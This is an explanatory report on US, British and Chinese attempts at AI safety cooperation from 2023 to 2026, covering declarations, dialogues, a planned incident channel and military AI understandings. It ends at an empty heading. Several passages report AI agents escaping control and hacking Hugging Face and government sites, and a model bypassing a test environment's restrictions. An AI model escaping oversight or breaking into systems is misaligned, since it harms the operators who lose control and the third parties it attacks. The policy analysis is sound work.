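# Why the United States and Britain have struggled to cooperate with China on AI safety

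## What do the three governments agree on, and what would count as joint action?

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have tried since 2023 to cooperate on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Britain has no major developer, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests systems that foreign companies build. The three governments signed a declaration on AI risk in November 2023. Chinese officials have since held separate talks with American and British officials, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. However, the United States and Britain have carried out very little joint work with China.

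The three governments are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are American examples, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the strongest Chinese models. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in a system this general, since a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding weak points in it.

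There is no settled definition of frontier AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected American and Chinese officials to try to agree on one at their talks in September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and Xi Jinping agreed at that month's summit to use the term, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Most researchers reserve the term for systems that far surpass human beings.

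### The risks that all three name

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, all three governments acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They agree that frontier models make cyberattacks easier, but they disagree about whose attacks to fear. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure, which Beijing called a smear, according to The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report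 'smears' China* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

The biological worry is that a model could guide someone without laboratory training through making a pathogen or a toxin.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop. Two incidents in 2026 made this less hypothetical for the United States and China. The Straits Times reported that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of an AISI test environment in August. Xi told a conference in Shanghai that July that AI should "always remain under human control".

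The last group is military accidents. A commander under time pressure may trust a wrong machine recommendation, or automated systems on two sides may escalate a clash before anyone has checked the facts. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge about their own arsenals in 2022. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi reached a somewhat broader agreement in November 2026, on human involvement in any major military operation (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

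### Who speaks for each government

Bessent leads US dealings with China on AI, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department ran the talks instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, speaks for the ministry on AI abroad, while the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees much of the AI regulation at home.

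AI Minister Kanishka Narayan speaks publicly for Britain. AISI is part of the technology department, as ARY News reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chris Jones, a Foreign Office director, has chaired the British side of the talks with China.

### Five steps from words to work

"Cooperation" can describe a joint press release or a joint laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use it to cover both "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration", in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. They concede that scholars do not agree on these terms. Their example of coordination is the statement of intent that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed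 in Seoul in 2024, and their example of collaboration is a safety test that the American and British institutes ran together.

Governments can coordinate without disclosing anything to each other, but collaboration requires at least one of them to disclose a failure, a method or a facility, which is the hard part for rivals. Five steps, ordered roughly by how much each side must disclose, give a scale for judging attempts to cooperate since 2023.

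1. Declaration. Governments sign a text about common aims and bind themselves to nothing that anyone could check. The Bletchley Declaration is the one such text devoted to AI risk that bears all three signatures.

2. Regular dialogue. Officials meet repeatedly to compare views. Sun and Jones chaired a British–Chinese meeting on 20 May 2025, recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the same pair met in Beijing exactly a year later, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). American and Chinese leaders have had to agree to start talking twice: Biden and Xi in November 2023, in what the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a modest deliverable, and Trump and Xi in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

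3. Incident notification. One government warns another when, for instance, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and starts attacking outside systems. Washington and Beijing both announced in September 2026 that they would create an incident channel for this purpose, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

4. Joint research or testing. Scientists from two governments examine the same model or work on the same technical problem. Britain does this with allies. Its renewed partnership with Canada provides for regular exchanges on evaluation methods and explores staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, in the government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) reprinted. With China, Britain has a joint science commission, but the four fields it took up in November 2025 were climate and environment, astronomy, health, and agriculture,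 according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*.

5. Verified limits. Governments promise not to build or do certain things and let each other check. No such agreement on AI exists among the three. Scientists from China and the West, meeting unofficially in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have proposed candidates for the limits themselves: their Beijing statement drew "red lines" at AI that copies itself autonomously and AI that deceives regulators. The checking would need machinery like that of the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent. Under the treaty one country flies unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over another, and the country below may inspect the aircraft first.

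Joint action begins at the third step. A meeting brings two governments into one room, but they can leave it having done nothing together.

Some recent attempts fall between two steps on this scale. Bessent expected the new US–China dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, Reuters reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Such an exchange goes further than ordinary diplomacy but not as far as running a test together. The leaders' undertakings on nuclear weapons and military operations resemble limits, but both count as declarations because neither came with a way of checking compliance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the 2026 talks that contained the later one.

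Governments don't have to take the steps in order, though one step can prepare for the next. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, and that research helped them move towards arms control agreements.

### How far the concerns overlapped in 2024

If the governments feared different things, that alone would explain why they have taken so little joint action. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tested whether this was true of the United States and China by reading what institutions in each country had written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, party documents, draft laws by scholars, and papers from AI companies. They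 excluded international declarations so that diplomatic courtesy would not inflate the apparent agreement.

Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and tagged every relevant passage by the risk or governance method it concerned. The tags came from an adapted version of AGORA, a scheme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed for sorting AI policy documents. They tagged 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence suggested different understandings or emphases.

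| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users cannot see how a system reaches its results; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks and other technical measures; new rules and institutions |
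| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Agreement is strongest on fairly ordinary matters of product quality. The risks that presidents discuss are in the middle row, "dangerous capabilities", where the grade averages over some large differences. Siddiqui and colleagues saw quite strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, although American sources discussed them more. Chinese standards officials included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard in 2024 but removed the reference from a later draft. A Chinese state-linked institute did test models for hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as forbidden content, like gambling and pornography, whereas American officials were asking how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. On self-replication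 and escape from human oversight, the researchers found some Chinese concern and far more American discussion.

Authors in both countries agreed more firmly that developers should guard against the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who has them run the model.

The study has several limitations. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate inter-coder reliability, the usual measure of whether separate readers would assign the same tags, so the distinction between "moderate" and "weak" rests on their judgment. The American half relies heavily on one text, Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Trump has since rescinded. The comparison did not include Britain. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of shared priorities, and the researchers note that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.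 The study supports the modest claim that in early 2024 American and Chinese institutions had enough concerns in common to fill an agenda.

### Whether the overlap has grown

The governments' positions on loss of control have changed, with most of the change coming from China. Five months after the researchers gathered their documents, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the third version, of September 2026, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments.

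The starkest statement came in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in an essay on the challenges of global AI governance by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI ability, they could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay also covers automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms whose misjudgments could make a conflict escalate faster. Its list of dangers is close to the American and British ones.

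Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting loss of trust between major powers has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and applications that improve daily life. None of these concerns a frontier model that escapes control. So although the essay is good evidence of a shared fear of losing control of AI, it does little to show that Beijing wants to start joint work on that problem soon.

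The essay's official weight is open to dispute. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may take the essay for the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

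American policy has moved less steadily. The second Trump administration began by dropping Biden's order and avoiding the word "safety". By the autumn of 2026, Bessent was naming uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state groups as subjects to raise with Beijing. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In the same remarks he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need watching. All of this newer evidence consists of selected statements, and there is no newer count comparable to that of Siddiqui and colleagues. Still, it makes a lack of common concern a weaker explanation for the scarcity of joint action than it would have been in 2024.

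### Main attempts, 2023–2026

| Date | Governments | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | All three | Sign the Bletchley Declaration | Declaration |
| November 2023 | US, China | Biden and Xi agree to open government talks on AI | Dialogue |
| March 2024 | US, China | China co-sponsors a US-led UN resolution on safe AI | Declaration |
| May 2024 | US, China | Officials hold AI talks in Geneva | Dialogue |
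| May 2024 | All three | US and UK join the Seoul summit's ministerial statement; China does not | Declaration |
| November 2024 | US, China | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear decisions | Declaration |
| February 2025 | All three | China signs the Paris summit statement; US and UK decline | Declaration |
| May 2025 | UK, China | Officials hold an AI dialogue in Beijing | Dialogue |
| November 2025 | UK, China | Science commission takes up four fields, without AI | Joint research outside AI |
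| May 2026 | US, China | Trump and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI | Dialogue |
| May 2026 | UK, China | Officials hold another AI dialogue in Beijing | Dialogue |
| September 2026 | US, China | Trump and Xi establish the SI Dialogue and agree to create the incident channel | Dialogue; notification agreed |
| November 2026 | US, China | Trump and Xi reach an unwritten understanding on humans in military decisions | Declaration |

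## What have the US–China talks on AI produced?

American and Chinese officials have held at least two formal meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Summits between their presidents have also produced one written sentence about nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding about military AI and a promise to set up an incident channel. Almost all of this is declaration or dialogue, the first two steps.

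### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks about AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the talks took place six months later. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration. The American delegation, under the National Security Council and the State Department, included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies.

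Geopolitechs infers from these choices that the governments wanted different things. Beijing gave the lead to diplomats who manage relations with the United States rather than to the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. It seems to have seen the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of risk.

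In the talks, the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese side objected strongly to US pressure on its AI industry, including the controls on chips. They also disagreed about who should shape global rules. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the United States preferred looser language about building a "global consensus".

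Each government then published its own account, with the Americans calling the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese calling it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The meeting produced no joint statement, project or framework for rules. The Geneva meeting barely reached the dialogue step on the five-step scale, because the two sides had met only once and not yet regularly.

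Geopolitechs reported that both governments agreed to a second round of talks, but it did not take place before Biden left office. The reason has to be inferred. The American election was six months away when the delegations left Geneva, so Chinese officials had reason to wait and see which administration they would be dealing with. The chip controls they had complained about also stayed in place. There is no sign that either government had become less worried about AI.

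### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The most specific written result of the period came from Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House statement and adds that the official Chinese summary echoed it. According to the American text, the two leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

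The undertaking covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves out AI that analyses early-warning data, ranks targets or advises the person who decides, although a false warning from such a system could lead that person to launch by mistake. It also leaves out conventional weapons. It does not define "control" or give either country a way to check the other's command system.

The statement changed little for Washington, which had made a similar pledge with Britain and France in 2022. But it was the first time China had made the statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and American officials had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. The statement did not obviously grow out of the AI dialogue, since the Geneva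 delegations were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions.

Chinese scholars have given the sentence more weight. Sun Chenghao (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls it a clear red line and a foundation for further work. He accepts that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. Instead, he proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, from deployment to decision, and identifying the risk that AI brings at each one. He would also invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. These are sensible tasks for a dialogue between governments, but no such dialogue was meeting at the end of 2024, and the sentence remains a declaration.

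Xi spent a good part of his opening remarks in Lima criticizing Biden's policy of tightly guarding a narrow set of technologies, which his diplomats had also complained about in Geneva. He said "small yard, high fences", as the policy is known, was no way for a major country to behave.

### The gap in 2025

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected him to restart talks on AI safety. But according to Geopolitechs, his administration stayed lukewarm, and the two governments' discussions of AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

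The United States and China were also fighting a trade war. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent, according to CNBC figures cited in The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). Trade in goods between the two countries fell by nearly 30 per cent over the year. The trade war eased when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October. China suspended its export controls on rare earths, the United States cut some tariffs, and both governments said they would continue to pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI.

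Sun Chenghao reads the Busan line as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats see a need to stay engaged with China on AI. It was a weak sign, since seven months passed before the leaders agreed to hold talks and almost a year before officials held any. Reuters reported in July 2026 that a meeting was planned for September, which the Washington Examiner noted would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

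### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. According to Xinhua's version of his remarks, he said that the countries, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Americans knew of the agreement from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Asked on Fox News whether he and Xi had agreed on guardrails, Trump said they had talked about it and that "we want to have some". He also said it was hard to propose guardrails to a competitor: "It does not really work that way too much." Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state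 actors don't get ahold of these models".

The Chinese version was therefore a formal statement of broad partnership, while the American version was an informal promise about a narrow danger. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found a similar difference in the two governments' general accounts of the visit, with Washington emphasizing deals and Beijing emphasizing a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

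The change in who handled the talks mattered more than the wording. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators now coordinated AI on both sides. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this sensible, because after many rounds of tariff talks the trade teams had the most frequent and stable channel. They also expected it to shift the AI dialogue towards trade matters such as export controls. Since then the negotiators have divided their time among AI safety, tariffs, farm goods and rare earths.

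### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. They discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to an AFP report in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that he expected another meeting in Shenzhen in November, where the risks discussed would include AI agents that escape control.

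China's commerce ministry described that weekend's talks as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. A spokesman said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Several headlines left out the reference to the trade mechanism, but the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier. Still, the New York meeting is the only known occasion in 2026 on which the two governments discussed AI below the level of the presidents.

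Over the following days, Trump rejected the idea of new restraints. On Monday he posted that the government "will rein things in if we have to", but on Tuesday he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday morning, hours before his talks with Xi, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said that this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

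Trump had said that Xi favoured a hands-off policy, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry then published an account of the talks that contradicted him about both countries. In this account, which *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length, Xi proposed that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump agreed that they should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation". The White House had published no account of its own by Friday morning.

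The US fact sheet came out late on Friday, and the Chinese government published its list of outcomes on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI from both documents together.

| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
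| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two passages match almost word for word apart from the name, so officials had probably negotiated the text. This makes the Washington outcome the best documented of 2026. But neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

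The name also became a small dispute. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Foreign Ministry replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but it did not say China would adopt the term. Three days after the summit ended, Guo was still calling the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", and Chinese accounts of the November summit also kept to "AI". Beijing appears to have accepted the Americans' use of the term without using it itself. The disagreement does not affect what the channel is supposed to cover, because the administration applies "SI" to all AI.

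Trump told reporters that Saturday that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, in remarks that CBS News recorded. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, putting the American lead at a year or more. His position, at least as of September, rules out most joint research and testing, but not an incident channel, which would carry warnings and need not involve sharing technology. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

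Washington renewed its dialogue with China on AI and promised incident notification. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should play the central role. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that he would accept no global mechanism.

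### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected an exchange on keeping human judgment in command, as well as the one on testing models. He also warned against illusions, saying that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, according to the prepared text quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

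The speech is the fullest American statement of purpose since the talks resumed, and it is warmer than anything Trump said in September. But Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was operating. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) treated the channel's implementation as the concrete measure of progress.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises Xinhua's account of the meeting. According to that account, Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The summary contains nothing about military operations.

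The military understanding emerged a day later, when Bessent described it on CNBC. He put it three ways in one interview:

- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises are quite different. Read literally, "any military decisions" would include an automated defence system firing at an incoming missile. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a commander could approve an attack and leave machines to choose every target in it. The last version would hardly constrain either army. It would also be easily compatible with the Autonomous Warfare Command that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

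With no written text, nobody outside the room can tell which of the three Xi accepted, and his published remark about human control is compatible with all of them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the White House did not answer a request for more detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that he supported clear limits on military AI but that there were still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The Lima sentence was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

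Trump's tone had changed by then, though not consistently. He spoke against "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, but later told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. He also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His condition was that regulation should not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

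It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue promised for November. The Reuters reports on the presidents' talks and on Bessent's interview mention no such meeting. If the presidents' conversation was the promised dialogue, then the dialogue has so far taken place only at their summits.

### Did politics or fear restart the talks?

One explanation for why the talks stopped after 2024 and started again in 2026 is that leaders talk about AI when it suits their wider dealings with each other. Another is that AI itself became more alarming. The dates allow a rough test of both.

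Political interest explains much better why the talks stopped. Between May 2024 and the end of 2025, the American president changed and then trade relations did, but AI models did not become safer and the warnings about them continued. The results of the talks also fit this explanation. The Lima sentence and all the agreements of 2026 were made at presidential summits, and the two known meetings of officials either carried out what a summit had decided or prepared for the next one. The Shenzhen summit also went ahead although the leaders had plenty of excuses to cancel it. The Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips three days earlier, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had recently lost his job over a spying scandal.

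Observers disagree about why Trump is interested in the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve them (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing, which had just signed up 28 countries as AI partners, was pulling ahead. Trump's remarks support Chan's explanation, since he mentioned the American lead almost every time he spoke about the talks. He also gave that lead as his reason for sharing nothing, so his confidence may also keep the talks from leading to joint work.

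Politics only partly explains why the talks restarted. The Busan meeting in October 2025 produced a truce and a friendly line about AI cooperation, but no talks followed. By May 2026, there was a new reason for concern as well as a truce. Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Beijing summit, that Mythos was at least part of the reason AI safety gained momentum in the days before the summit.

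According to Lee, officials in Beijing first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful tools for cyberattack and defence and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This worry is more about a rival's AI than about AI escaping human control, but it gave Beijing a reason to want rules.

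The hacking incidents involving AI agents came too late to have caused the agreement in May. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Break-ins at an Australian government data portal and several US government pages also came to light, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. By 21 July, Reuters was already reporting plans for the September talks.

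The incidents seem to have changed the agenda. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. In September he proposed incident notification and listed uncontrollable agents among the subjects for discussion. An escaped agent creates a problem between governments that a stolen model does not, because the country it attacks has to decide whether anyone intended it to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

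The hacks may have made the idea of a crisis channel urgent without being its source. In May, before any agent escaped, Lee was already suggesting that the two countries might agree on crisis communication, and Paul Triolo was suggesting crisis channels in the same *Forum*. The companies' public appeals did not prompt the idea either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system on 23 September, three days after Bessent had met He. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

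There is little sign that Trump himself acted out of fear. Earlier in September he had called worries about AI a hoax. The concern seems to have been Bessent's, and Trump let him pursue it as long as it didn't hurt the US in the race with China. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

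Most likely, improved relations made talks possible, Mythos gave them a subject, and the hacks gave them their first practical task. This explanation is based on the talks stopping and restarting only once, and on motives inferred from public remarks. A Trump visit to Beijing would have needed some announcements anyway, and AI was an easy one to add.

### The Miami summit

Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be the presidents' next meeting and their fourth of the year, but AiF's report mentions no plans for AI. American officials have planned for the meeting since at least the summer, when Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's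 own agenda.

The AI dialogue has depended on an unusually rapid series of summits, four in eight months. Republican setbacks in the American midterm elections in November are unlikely to end the contacts. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that Congress could complicate matters with hearings and investigations but that the White House would still have great influence over China policy. A year with fewer summits could damage the dialogue more than a hostile Congress. The incident channel would need officials on duty in both countries even when no summit was near, and neither government has yet named them.

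## What has Britain achieved with China since the Bletchley summit?

Britain persuaded China to sign the first international statement on AI risk in 2023, and the two governments have since held official AI dialogues in May 2025 and May 2026. Their officials have met in successive years without a leaders' summit to prompt them, which American and Chinese officials have not managed. But Britain and China have announced no joint action on AI, whereas the United States and China at least have an incident channel to set up.

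### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His decision to invite China caused an outcry. In September, newspapers had revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, according to a commentary in the South China Morning Post.

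Petropoulos supported inviting China in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, arguing that people can copy a dangerous model across borders quickly and cheaply, so Britain is only as safe as the least cautious developer anywhere. He compared leaving China out to disinviting the Soviet Union from nuclear arms talks. Sunak (2023) likewise said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers.

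The summit produced only a declaration, so the comparison with arms talks was generous. Truss's objection also made too much of the summit, because the Bletchley Declaration asked for so little that China could hardly break it. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed it resolved to identify common risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies, collaborating "as appropriate". They also supported an international research network and agreed to meet again. The declaration set no level of danger at which a developer should stop, and it did not oblige any government to test a model or report an accident. Shortly before the summit, *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, a comment from the London research institute Chatham House, predicted that the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework.

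On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. China was not among these governments. Chinese officials attended both days, but the organisers did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that Britain and the United States also made their own agreements on safety standards, under which the American standards institute would work with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI.

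At the 2023 summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms. China wanted access to the newest models, while Britain wanted to find out what they could do. Since then, Britain has included China in discussions but reserved testing for its allies.

One lasting product of the summit is the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. It drew on 100 experts put forward by 30 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, and by international bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and the British government provides staff support, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The report probably comes closer to joint research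 than anything else the three governments have backed. But the experts write independently and review existing evidence rather than examine a model together, and no government has to disclose anything for the report to be published.

### Official talks, 2024–2026

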